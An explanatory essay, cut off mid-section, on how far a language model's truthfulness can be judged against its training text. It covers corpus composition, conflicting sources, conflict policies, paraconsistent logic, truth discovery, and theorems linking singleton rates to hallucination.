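# How far a language model's truthfulness can be judged against the quality of its training text

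## What a model's answer can be compared with

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model gets most of what it can state about the world from its training corpus, a very large body of text that people mostly wrote for other people to read. The corpus includes encyclopedia entries and research papers, as well as sales copy, novels, rumours and honest mistakes.

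Most users want truthfulness, the degree to which a model's assertions are true of the world, whatever its sources said. Yet a model that repeats a false claim found a thousand times in its corpus has, in one sense, done what its training rewards. Whether to blame the model or the text depends partly on definitions and partly on how the text shapes the answers. Understanding that influence requires knowing how developers build these systems.

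### Pretraining and post-training

Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes from a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describe the building of a chatbot in three steps. Developers train a program to predict the next word of the corpus. They then run this predictor over and over, adding each predicted word to the text so far, which gives them a "base model" that can write whole passages. Finally they refine the base model into an assistant. The long first stage of learning from the corpus is pretraining, and the later refinement is post-training. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or fragments of words.)

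Suppose a page in the pretraining corpus contains the sentence "Breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck." Given the first four words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. It gives "seven" 0.50, "bad" 0.30 and "no" 0.05, and spreads the rest over other words. The page continues with "seven", so the model's penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word, −ln 0.50, or about 0.69. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "seven" more probable after those four words, and moves on to the next word. The loss for a whole page is the sum of these penalties, and pretraining reduces their average over the corpus.

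Suppose another model is more accurate about mirrors and gives "no" a probability of 0.90 and "seven" only 0.02. Its loss on the same word is −ln 0.02, about 3.91, which is more than five times as large. The more accurate model gets the worse score on this page, but it would get the better score on a page that debunks superstitions. The best predictor is a model that can tell from the surrounding text what sort of page the text comes from. Knowing what is true can therefore help with prediction, but the score rewards likely text whether or not it is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) likewise notes that no statement in the corpus is labelled true or false, and that the model gets only examples of fluent language to imitate.

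The mirror is a real case. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives it as an example of the misconceptions that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would still repeat after a prompt to answer accurately. Researchers call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that a model gives because people often write it.

Post-training is the first stage in which a model is trained to prefer some answers over others. It is well documented for Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI published along with their training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe three kinds of post-training: the model imitates sample responses, then learns from pairs of better and worse responses, then attempts tasks and gets a reward when its output passes a check, such as whether code runs correctly. For the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training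 took about 9 days, compared with about 47 days for pretraining and the two shorter stages that followed it. Post-training can make a model more careful with facts, but the model has already learned most of its facts and errors by then.

### What the corpus contains

Training text comes mainly from the web. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that developers combine web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of them, with computer code, digitised books, scientific papers and Wikipedia. In the Olmo 3 pretraining corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, web pages make up 76.1%, academic documents 13.6%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together 0.04%.

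In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by kind of page. Personal blogs were the largest group, at 22.9%, followed by product pages at 11.5%, news articles at 9.0%, and comment sections and discussion forums at 8.3%. Knowledge articles, defined as neutral in style and from a moderated or reputable site, made up 3.6%, academic writing 2.7%, and stories, poems and song lyrics 1.9%. The last figure probably understates the place of fiction, because a good deal of writing about fiction doesn't look like fiction. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists fandom.com among the most frequent sites in Common Crawl, and its fan encyclopedias describe the geography and history of invented worlds in the flat tone of a reference work.

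Some pages were true when they were written but are now out of date. The web pages in Olmo 3's corpus come from crawls up to the end of 2024, and its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023. The problem is serious enough in medicine to have its own literature, including *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge in language models. The study also reports that Dolma, an open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens, contains 89 billion tokens from the discussion site Reddit, about twenty times the 4.3 billion from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

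Propaganda makes up a much larger share of the web in some languages than in English. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched two widely used open corpora for pages from state media and found 118 million articles. In 2025, these made up only 0.19% of all English pages, but 93% of them came from outlets under government control. In 2013, the state media share was somewhat larger, and 39% of it came from such outlets. Part of the recent rise occurred because many independent broadcasters have blocked the programs that collect pages for such corpora. In Uyghur, state media supplied 17.8% of all pages. A page from a government-controlled outlet can still be true, and a state broadcaster's football results are as reliable as anyone's. But Li and colleagues also found Russian and Ukrainian state media taking opposite positions on Crimea. A corpus that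 includes both is contradictory, meaning that different documents in it give incompatible answers to the same question.

The number of pages on each side of such a question can depend on many things besides the evidence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, defends extra filtering of Russian-language pages on the grounds that Russian law suppresses one side of certain debates. The apparent consensus among the remaining pages is partly the result of censorship.

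Developers filter their training text for "quality", but they use the word in a special sense. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to favour pages that resemble a set of good examples, mostly chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from a forum, over pages that resemble an ordinary sample of the web. The score measures how closely a page resembles the examples, and nobody checks the page's claims. Wettig and colleagues found that a very similar filter raised the share of creative writing from 1.9% to 5.4% and the share of comment sections and forums from 8.3% to 12.4%. Another popular filter, which scores pages for educational value, raised the share of knowledge articles from 3.6% to 15.2%. A corpus can therefore be of high quality in the developers' sense and still contain many false statements, and the accuracy of the text is what matters for the truth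 of a model's answers.

### The world, the corpus and the document

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the Summer Olympics in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for unsupported answers, to separate three comparisons that people often confuse. In their example, someone asks a model at the end of 2024 where the most recent Summer Games took place. The model's training corpus ends in September 2023, and it answers Tokyo, in 2021. The answer is wrong about the world, because Paris had held the Games a few months earlier, but it is right according to the corpus, which could not have reported them.

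When the user supplies a document with the question, the model's answer can also be compared with that document. Suppose the document wrongly states that the 2024 Games took place in Cape Town, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true but contradicts the document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address.

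There is no agreed vocabulary for these failures. OpenAI uses "hallucination" for any plausible but false statement. Bang and colleagues use it only for answers that are inconsistent with the training corpus (extrinsic hallucination) or with the supplied document (intrinsic hallucination), whether or not the answers are false. They treat falsity about the world separately, as a matter of factuality. By their definition, "Tokyo" is not a hallucination, but "Paris" is one when given in reply to the question about the document.

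Which comparison matters depends on who is asking. Someone who wants a contract summarised needs the summary to match the contract, including its errors, while a patient asking about a drug needs the answer to match the facts about the drug. Hardly any users need an answer to match the training corpus. That comparison is useful mainly to researchers, because it can separate faults in the text from faults in how the model learned from it or used it. It is also the hardest to make, since many developers do not publish their corpora. Bang and colleagues work around this by asking about Wikipedia articles, which they assume every large corpus includes, and about invented things, which no corpus should include.

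A text is usually said to support an answer if it entails the answer, meaning that a reader who accepts the text must accept the answer too. Tests of language software use a slightly looser definition, which *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) records: a text *t* entails a claim *h* if "a human reading t would infer that h is most likely true". The reader may use common knowledge, such as that presidents are citizens of their countries, so "The president of Peru opened the museum on Tuesday" entails "A Peruvian citizen opened the museum". The second sentence does not entail the first, because the citizen might not be the president. The text must also cover the whole claim, so the first sentence does not entail that a Peruvian citizen opened the museum in the rain.

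Entailment does not require the text to be true. The sentence about the mirror entails that mirror-breakers can expect bad luck. Truth and support can therefore come apart in both directions:

| | Supported by the corpus | Not supported by the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Paris is the capital of France." | A guess at a stranger's birthday that happens to be right |
| **False** | "The most recent Summer Olympics were in Tokyo", from a model whose corpus ends in 2023 | A description of the stock of a Hong Kong bookshop that never existed |

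If answers are scored only for truth, a lucky guess at a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, gets the same mark as correctly naming the capital of France. If they are scored only for support in the corpus, the outdated answer about Tokyo gets full marks. It can also be unclear which answers belong in the cell for true but unsupported ones. A model might combine facts from several documents to reach a true conclusion that none of them states, and whether the corpus supports that conclusion depends on how much inference one allows. Honesty is a separate property. Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it states only what is true, and honest if it states only what it believes.

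### One hundred documents about the brain

The table is based on the assumption that the corpus either supports an answer or does not. That assumption fails when the corpus contradicts itself.

A hypothetical corpus has 100 documents on how much of their brains people use. Sixty repeat the myth that people use only 10%. The other 40 correct it, and 10 of these appeared in medical journals. The myth is old and has appeared in respectable places, including the 1929 *World Almanac*. It is false. Brain scans show activity in all areas, and damage to almost any area impairs some ability.

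Suppose a user asks a model trained on this corpus what share of their brains people use, and the model answers "10%". The answer is false when compared with the world, but comparing it with the corpus is harder. Sixty of the documents each entail the answer, and the other 40 each entail that it is wrong. Because the documents contradict each other, it is unclear what the corpus as a whole entails. Under classical logic, contradictory premises entail every claim, so the corpus would also entail that people use 37% of their brains.

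Judging an answer also requires a conflict policy, which is a rule for handling sources that disagree, and the obvious policies give different results. Counting all the documents favours the myth by 60 to 40. Counting only medical journals favours the correction by 10 to 0. If one supporting document is enough, "10%" and "nearly all of it" are both acceptable.

Pretraining rewarded the model for predicting all 100 documents, most of which are wrong. If the model still answers correctly, something must have led it to favour the 40 correct documents, and it is not obvious what, since no label marked them as true. It is also not obvious whether to describe the model as more accurate than its training text or as repeating the more accurate part of it.

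## Arguments for and against judging answers by the training text

A model that answers "10%" to the question about the brain repeats the claim found in most of its training documents on the subject. Bang and colleagues would call the answer a factual error but not a hallucination, because some part of the training corpus supports it, even if other parts contradict it. They apply the same rule to controversial statements.

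There are two arguments for keeping the corpus standard separate from truth. First, checking facts requires an authority outside the model, and such an authority "can be difficult to define and even controversial at times". Second, a corpus is a finite body of text that the developer chose. Two economists who disagree about whether minimum wages raise unemployment could still agree on whether a corpus contains a page claiming that they do.

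The other reason is that different faults need different remedies. The model that names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host because its corpus is out of date needs newer information, for example from a search engine. Training it to say "I don't know" more often would do little good, because its corpus contains a clear answer. A model that describes the book collection of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that Bang and colleagues invented, should decline to answer, because no additional text could teach it about Storyhouse. A test that only counts false answers would treat the two models alike.

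This is a good reason to measure the two faults separately, but a weaker reason to value agreement with the corpus for its own sake, which Bang and colleagues do not argue for. They call learned falsehoods undesirable and want developers to track them with tests of factuality.

### Holding models to the truth

Evans and colleagues judge AI systems by what is true, and they see imitation of human text as one reason the systems give false answers. When they wrote, GPT-3 answered that people use only 10% of their brains. The researchers argue that it did so because it was good at its training task, so a larger model trained the same way would not fix the problem, though they call this argument speculative. When asked for the closest supermarket, GPT-3 gave the corner of Main Street and Elm Street, which may be right for some Americans but was wrong in Oxford, where the researchers were.

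Their standard forbids negligent falsehoods but does not require a system to be infallible. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. A judge would consider what information the system had, how well AI systems of the day could understand the topic, and how strict the field's standards are. The judge could also compare the system with others of its kind. Suppose a sales program claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it. The claim was negligent if nearly all other sales programs would have given a more accurate answer or admitted ignorance.

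The training text matters under this standard only as a possible excuse. A system that could not have learned about the Paris Games was not negligent in answering "Tokyo". But if its developer should reasonably have given it that information, Evans and colleagues would hold the developer responsible. They take a similar view of developers who give their systems misleading information, so a developer would have a weak defence if it blamed false answers on training text full of myths.

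It is difficult to decide who should judge what is true. Evans and colleagues discuss expert panels, prediction markets and open communities like Wikipedia, but worry that political interests could capture any such body. On questions where informed people disagree, such as the effect of minimum wages on employment, they suggest penalising only overconfident claims. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Bang and colleagues hope to avoid this kind of arbitration by looking only at the training text.

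### A reference world, a view and a conflict policy

Liu and colleagues argue that every test of hallucination already contains a choice of standard, usually an unstated one. Their definition has four parts, which the Olympics question can illustrate:

- **W**, the reference world, represents what is true for the purposes of the test. It consists of a set *S* of possible states of the world, a set *H* of possible interaction histories (instructions, conversations, logs) and a set *R* of rules for which combinations of state and history are allowed. Here the states differ in which city held the latest Games, the history contains the user's question, and a rule might be that official Olympic records settle who the host was.
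- **V**, the view function, picks out the part of *W* that is relevant to an input *x* and available to the model. If the user supplies a document, the view includes it. If the model must answer from memory, the view is empty.
- **P**, the conflict policy, determines which source wins when sources disagree, for example that a supplied document overrides the model's memory.
- **T**, the truth function, takes the input *x* and a single claim *c* and returns "true", "false" or "unknown", given *W* and *P*.

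Let *C(y)* be the set of separate claims in a model's output *y*. Then:

*y* hallucinates if and only if *T(x, c)* = false for at least one claim *c* in *C(y)*.

The three comparisons in Bang and colleagues' Olympics example then correspond to three choices of *W*: the real world at the end of 2024, the model's corpus, and the user's document.

The definition does not fit their view perfectly. If the corpus never mentions Storyhouse, the truth function should return "unknown" for the claim that the shop has a fine book collection, and only "false" counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues similarly mark a claim as unknown when a model gives a population of two million for Freedonia, a country invented for a Marx Brothers film. Bang and colleagues, however, count the description of Storyhouse as a clear hallucination. Getting that result with the corpus as *W* requires a rule that whatever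 the corpus does not mention is false, and that rule would also count a true statement about a real but obscure shop as a hallucination.

The framework is easiest to apply where the tester controls the whole world. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) builds tests from small grid-shaped game worlds, chess positions and records of computer sessions. Some of the grid worlds contain signposts or notice boards that contradict what the model has already observed. The stated policy is that answers should be based on the model's own observations, but the models tended to follow the signs. Their answers would have been correct under the opposite policy. The stated policy is easy to defend here because the software, unlike a training corpus, comes with a record of the facts. It stores the position of every door and object, so the tester can show that the signs are wrong.

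### What a contradictory corpus entails

It is tempting to think that the corpus standard can do without a conflict policy, since one could simply ask what the corpus entails. The rule of classical logic that contradictory premises entail every claim defeats this idea. The proof of the rule goes back to William of Soissons, a logician in twelfth-century Paris, and two documents about the brain are enough to run it:

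1. One document states that people use only 10% of their brains.
2. It follows that either people use only 10% of their brains or Storyhouse exists, because an "either–or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is.
3. Another document states that it is false that people use only 10% of their brains.
4. That rules out the first half of the statement in step 2, so Storyhouse exists.

Any other claim could take the place of Storyhouse, so no answer could ever count as unsupported.

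People who meet a contradiction do not infer every possible claim from it, and some logicians have built systems that do not either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) describes many of these systems. One of its examples is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons orbited without radiating energy, although the equations the theory relied on required them to radiate. Physicists did not infer every possible claim about electrons from this contradiction. Another example is a computer that stores information from many sources. Deleting the contradictions does not fully solve the problem, because no general procedure can find them all.

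In 1948 the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski published the earliest formal system of this kind that the encyclopedia describes in detail. It treats a body of statements as a discussion, in which a claim holds if it is true according to at least one participant. If the participants are documents, this is very close to Bang and colleagues' rule that support from any part of the corpus is enough. Both "10%" and "nearly all of it" hold, and Storyhouse no longer follows. The drawback is that the system does not combine statements from different participants. If one document states that a chemist was born in Porto and another that Porto is in Portugal, it does not follow that she was born in Portugal. Many useful things a model can do with its corpus are inferences of this sort.

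Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed a less restrictive repair in 1970. They allow a reasoner to combine premises as long as the premises are consistent with each other. For a corpus, this means forming the largest possible sets of documents that contain no contradiction, and accepting whatever follows from at least one of these sets. It then follows that the chemist is Portuguese by birth, and Storyhouse still does not follow. This method stops a contradiction from spreading through the corpus, but logic alone cannot determine which side to believe. The 60 documents that repeat the brain myth and the 40 that correct it end up in different sets, so both answers remain acceptable.

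### Four policies for one hundred documents

In the hypothetical corpus, 60 documents support the brain myth and 40 contradict it, including 10 from medical journals. The four conflict policies below lead to different judgments of the two answers.

| Conflict policy | "10%" | "Nearly all of it" |
|---|---|---|
| Any support: one document is enough | Accepted | Accepted |
| Majority: the most common answer wins | Accepted | Rejected |
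| Unanimity: all documents must agree | Rejected | Rejected |
| Reliability: a medical journal counts as five documents | Rejected | Accepted |

The policies produce all four possible pairs of verdicts, even though the model, the corpus and the world are the same in every row.

Under the "any support" policy of Bang and colleagues, an answer is not a hallucination if any document in the corpus supports it. This policy becomes more lenient as the corpus grows, because a new document can add support for an answer but never remove it. A developer could therefore lower a model's hallucination rate, by this definition, by adding false pages to the corpus. A corpus of trillions of tokens includes satire and encyclopedias of invented worlds, so almost all common errors will have a supporting page somewhere.

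If an answer counts as supported only when every source agrees, one page arguing that the Earth is flat would make "round" unsupported, and the only safe reply would be that the sources disagree. Majority voting avoids this problem, but the result depends on what counts as a separate vote. Suppose that 60 documents repeat a myth and 40 correct it, but 45 of the 60 are copies of a single article. If each copy counts, the myth wins. If the copies count as one document, the myth has 16 votes and the correction wins with 40.

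Weighting by reliability gives the true answer here only because the chosen weight is large enough. If a journal article counts as *w* documents, the correction has 10*w* + 30 votes against 60 for the myth, so it wins only if *w* is greater than 3. If journal articles count double, the myth still wins by 60 to 50.

Bang and colleagues use a different policy in practice. Their test questions come from Wikipedia pages, and their software marks an answer as a hallucination if it disagrees with the page, without searching for other documents that might support it. That is a sensible way to build a test, but it means Wikipedia overrides every other source.

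### Where reliability weights come from

Most people would choose the fourth policy for a question about the brain, since medical journals are more reliable on the subject than an average web page. "Reliable" here means "usually right", and anyone who calls the journals reliable has already compared them with the facts or trusts others who have. The weights therefore seem to depend on the outside judgement of truth that the corpus standard was meant to avoid.

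Computer scientists who work on "truth discovery", however, estimate the reliability of sources from the sources' own claims, without an answer key. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual procedure. The software gives each source a starting weight, usually the same for all, and picks the answer with the most total weight on each question. It then raises the weight of sources that often gave the winning answers, lowers the others, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. A minority answer can win if its sources have good records on other questions.

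In an example from Li and colleagues, three sources disagree about the birthplaces of six politicians. Sources 1 and 3 list Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya, and source 2 lists it as Hawaii. Li and colleagues report that majority voting gives Kenya and truth discovery gives Hawaii. But nothing in the example favours source 2 over source 3. The two agree with each other on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt, and all three sources differ on Gandhi. Source 1 agrees once with each of them, with source 2 on Washington and with source 3 on Obama. A method that uses only agreement must therefore give sources 2 and 3 the same weight, unless it happens to break the tie over Gandhi in favour of one of them. With equal weights, source 2 cannot outvote sources 1 and 3 together, and readers find the Hawaii result convincing because they already know where Obama was born.

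The method has a better chance with more data than the three sources and six questions in this example. If careless sources make different mistakes, they will seldom agree with other sources, while careful sources will keep agreeing with each other because each question has only one right answer. The method could then give medical journals a high weight based on their record on thousands of other questions, and that weight could settle the question about the brain in their favor.

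The reply fails when many sources make the same mistake. *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification* (2023) points out that truth-discovery methods often begin by giving all voters equal weight, so voters who share the majority's error in the first round get a higher reliability score in the second. On the brain question, the myth wins the first round by 60 to 40. If the method then doubled the weight of the winning side, the myth would lead by 120 to 40. The journals could overcome that lead only if they had a good record on other questions. Myths, propaganda and copied articles all produce shared mistakes, and nobody can tell how common these are from the corpus alone. Anyone who uses the method has to make an assumption about the world, that such mistakes are uncommon. If people prefer one policy because it tends to select true answers, they are using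 truth as the standard and the corpus as evidence.

### Imitated errors, secret corpora and old pages

The most common complaint about the corpus standard is that it excuses imitative falsehoods. A user who is told that people use 10% of their brains is misinformed, even if 60 training documents repeat the claim. Bang and colleagues can answer that they have only moved the error into another category, where it still counts against the model. This answer holds as long as developers publish both results. But many readers take "hallucination" to mean any false statement, so a company could mislead them by advertising a low hallucination rate in the narrower sense for a model that repeats popular myths.

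A more practical objection is that most corpora are secret. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model whose corpus is public. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) chose GPT-J because its pretraining corpus is open and contains nothing from after 2020. They could then train it on newer Wikipedia articles, knowing that these were not in its pretraining data. The drawback is that the results come from an older model, far behind current ones.

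Another solution is to ask about things that do not exist, as Bang and colleagues did with Storyhouse. *PhantomBench* (2026) applies this idea to the problem of rare concepts, where models invent the most and testers often have no reliable answer to check against. If the concept is invented, the tester knows that any confident description is wrong. Models behaved similarly on invented and rare concepts. Such questions show whether a model fabricates when its training text offers no support for an answer. They don't help with the brain question, where the text supports both sides.

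Old pages cause a deeper problem than the Olympics example suggests. A corpus that ends in September 2023 will also contain pages from 2017, which give Rio de Janeiro as the host of the latest Summer Games, and pages from 2013, which give London. If support from any page is enough, a model could answer "London" at the end of 2024 without hallucinating. A rule that each page supports only claims about its own date would exclude "London", but it would also exclude "Tokyo", because a page from 2023 would not support a claim about the end of 2024. Accepting "Tokyo" and rejecting "London" requires a further rule that newer pages override older ones.

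That rule suits questions about the Olympics because the host changes every four years. It would be a bad rule for questions about the brain, where a new blog post could override an old anatomy textbook. Choosing between the two rules requires knowing which facts change, which is again knowledge of the world.

### What the comparison can diagnose

Comparing answers with the corpus is still useful for diagnosing errors. If a model answers "10%", a developer can look for the source of the error in the text, and might remove the myth, add better documents or train the model to prefer medical sources. If the model instead answers "about half", all four policies reject the answer because none of the 100 documents gives that figure. This would be an example of what Bang and colleagues describe, where contradictory text leads a model to an answthat matches no part of it. Removing the myth might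 help, but the developer would also have to ask why the model blended two incompatible claims into a third.

Comparing answers with the training text can reveal a fault that a test of truth would miss. Ramesh and colleagues studied differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise so that no single passage has much influence on the model. They trained GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles with and without this method, and had both versions write articles from titles alone. Five graduate students then judged whether individual claims from the generated articles on 30 AI topics were true and, separately, whether the original Wikipedia articles supported them.

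On the 15 topics where both versions had done poorly in an automated check, the average truth score was 0.18 without the privacy method and 0.17 with it, so by that measure the method seemed to do almost no harm. But the average support score fell from 0.19 to 0.09. On the 15 topics where both had done well, truth fell from 0.51 to 0.43 and support from 0.54 to 0.32. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense if the private version learned less from the new articles and partly made up for it with true statements from elsewhere, such as its earlier training. A developer who wanted to know whether the model had learned from those articles would need the support score, while a reader of the finished articles would care about the truth score.

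## What proofs say about errors in the text and errors in the model

A model can give false answers even if its training corpus contains no falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala proved this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI paper they wrote with two co-authors, extends the proof. Another group has proved that a model can be more accurate than any of the people who wrote its corpus. The two results are compatible because the first concerns questions the corpus barely covers, while the second concerns questions many sources answer.

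No proof can show that every possible model errs, because a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that recites random pages from an error-free corpus. But both predict new text poorly. Kalai and Vempala's proof applies to models that predict well in a particular sense, called calibration.

### Calibration and unseen facts

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Even someone who forecasts the annual average every day meets this requirement. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to a language model's statements. If the model is calibrated, the statements that it generates with a probability of about one in a million also have, on average, about that probability in the kind of text that the corpus came from.

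Suppose the corpus is a large sample of true statements. More text of the same kind would contain some facts that the sample missed, so a calibrated model has to reserve some probability for new facts. But it has no basis for identifying which unseen statements are true. If the corpus never mentions a woman's birthday, all 365 dates are equally plausible, and the model spreads its probability over them. Only one date is right, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

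The probability in question depends on how many facts the sample missed. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the sample alone. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she saw only once. If she crosses out one sighting at random, there is a 20% chance that its species appears nowhere else on her list. The chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is therefore also about 20%. In a corpus, the sightings are mentions of facts, and the singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of mentions.

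Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

Here *F* is the number of true facts of the relevant kind, *H* is the number of similar falsehoods, and *n* is the number of training documents. The bound works best for facts with very many false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. If half of all posts about such lunches appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. The bound is of little use for birthdays, because each has only 364 false alternatives. The third term is then 300/364, or about 0.82, which cancels out most singleton rates.

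The proof also leaves some well-known errors unexplained. Chatbots are known for inventing references, and a court has fined lawyers $5,000 for citing made-up cases. But most real publications appear in many places, so few references are singletons (facts that appear only once in the training text), and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause. Their argument does not cover arithmetic errors either, because a model can learn the rules and work out sums it has never seen.

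### From writing statements to judging them

The OpenAI paper derives a more general bound by comparing a model's writing with a yes-or-no test. Half the items in the test are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the source text. The other half are falsehoods, drawn at random from all the plausible ones. The task is to mark each item as valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test. A program looks up the probability that the model gives to each statement, and marks the statement as valid if that probability is above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible falsehoods. The theorem is:

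error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − δ

- The **error rate** is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false.
- The **misclassification rate** is the share of test items that the program marks wrongly. Someone who flipped a coin would score 50%.
- ***V*/*E*** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. For birthdays it is 1/364, or 2/364 if "I don't know" also counts as valid.
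- **δ** is a calibration gap. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that clears the threshold and the share of the source text that does.

A model that would misjudge 10% of the items must therefore produce falsehoods at least 20% of the time, minus the two corrections. The proof uses the fact that twice the misclassification rate equals the share of false items that the program accepts plus the share of valid items that it rejects.

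1. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/*E*. If the program accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, the model generates those falsehoods more than a tenth of the time.
2. Rejected valid items are source text that falls below the threshold. The model's own output falls below the threshold about equally often, to within δ.
3. Some of that low-probability output is valid. But there are at most *V* such statements, each with a probability of at most 1/*E*, so together they make up at most *V*/*E* of the output. The rest is false.
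4. Adding the falsehoods from steps 1 and 3 gives the bound.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose that 70% of the source text is above the threshold, but only 60% of the model's output is. Training could then reduce the loss by raising the probability of every statement above the threshold by the same factor and lowering the others to compensate. If such a simple change would still reduce the loss, the model has not finished training. The argument does not depend on the model predicting one word at a time or on a particular neural network design.

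### Ten thousand birthdays

In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

For facts of this kind, the OpenAI paper proves a second bound. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, that this answer is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that the training text either gives it or says "I don't know". For *N* training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

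error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate, and *E* is now the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays.

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 mentions of birthdays, all correct, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, so the singleton rate is 20%. A calibrated model should then get about 20% of birthdays wrong, if users ask about people as often as the source text mentions them. Most of these errors concern people whom the corpus never mentions. The model may have memorised the 2,000 birthdays that appear once, but their share of all mentions indicates how often users will ask about people missing from the corpus.

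The 10,000 are mentions, not people. If the corpus instead covered 10,000 people, 2,000 of them once and the other 8,000 five times each, it would contain 42,000 mentions, and the singleton rate would be only 4.8%.

The 20% figure is also an approximation for large corpora. With 10,000 mentions, the term with the logarithm is 0.90, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. With 100 million mentions and the same singleton rate, that term falls to 0.015, and the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18% minus δ. The paper also describes a training method that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this case, so the bound could not be much stronger.

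Every training statement in this example is true, so the corpus cannot support a false answer. Judging answers by truth or by the corpus therefore identifies the same errors. But the text still affects the error rate through its coverage, because a corpus with fewer gaps would have a lower singleton rate. The quality of a corpus thus depends on how much it covers as well as on how much of it is true.

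### False statements in the corpus

OpenAI's paper treats errors in the text much more briefly, under the phrase "garbage in, garbage out", and gives no theorem about them. It notes that pretrained models can reproduce errors from their corpora, and that post-training reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The researchers expect flawed text to push error rates above their bounds, which is plausible, but the proofs can't show this because they assume error-free text.

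Another limitation of the 2023 framework is that it does not define truth independently of the source text, as Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation*. It counts any statement that the source text can contain as a "fact". If the source includes both of the contradictory answers to the question about the brain, both count as facts, and a model that repeats the myth does not count as hallucinating. The theorem is therefore about agreement with the source text, and is about truth only when that text is true.

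Das and Srivastava also prove that a model which generates any unseen statements will almost certainly generate false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. They keep the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that spreads its probability widely gives most of it to falsehoods, because they vastly outnumber facts, while a model that concentrates on a few statements has no basis for choosing true ones. Calibration still matters because it forces a model to generate unseen statements.

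The assumption about unseen statements is strong because it rules out inference. For the chemist born in Porto, "She was born in Portugal" is far more likely to be true than "She was born in Peru", even if neither sentence appears in the corpus. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, observe that under the original assumptions a model can say almost nothing that is both new and true. They add a class of unseen statements that the corpus makes plausible but does not confirm or rule out. If each of these has a 50% chance of being true, a model that generates them will produce, on average, one discovery for every falsehood.

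Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the idea by training gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of singletons, training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from 0% to 100%. The test materials had entered a database after the date of the training set. As the share of singletons rose, the model correctly identified more of the test materials. On unseen materials from the older version of the database, correct and false proposals both became more common. When the researchers repeated part of the training three or five times, which made the model less calibrated, the number of test materials it identified no longer rose with the share of singletons. A high singleton rate therefore leads to more new statements, both true and false. How many of them are true depends on how much the known cases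 reveal about the unknown ones, and one person's birthday reveals nothing about another's.

### Experiments with films and invented biographies

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between singletons and false statements directly. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one alone. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, from the film database IMDb. They trained each model on 10,000 statements, varied how often statements repeated, and had the model generate 10,000 of its own. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%.

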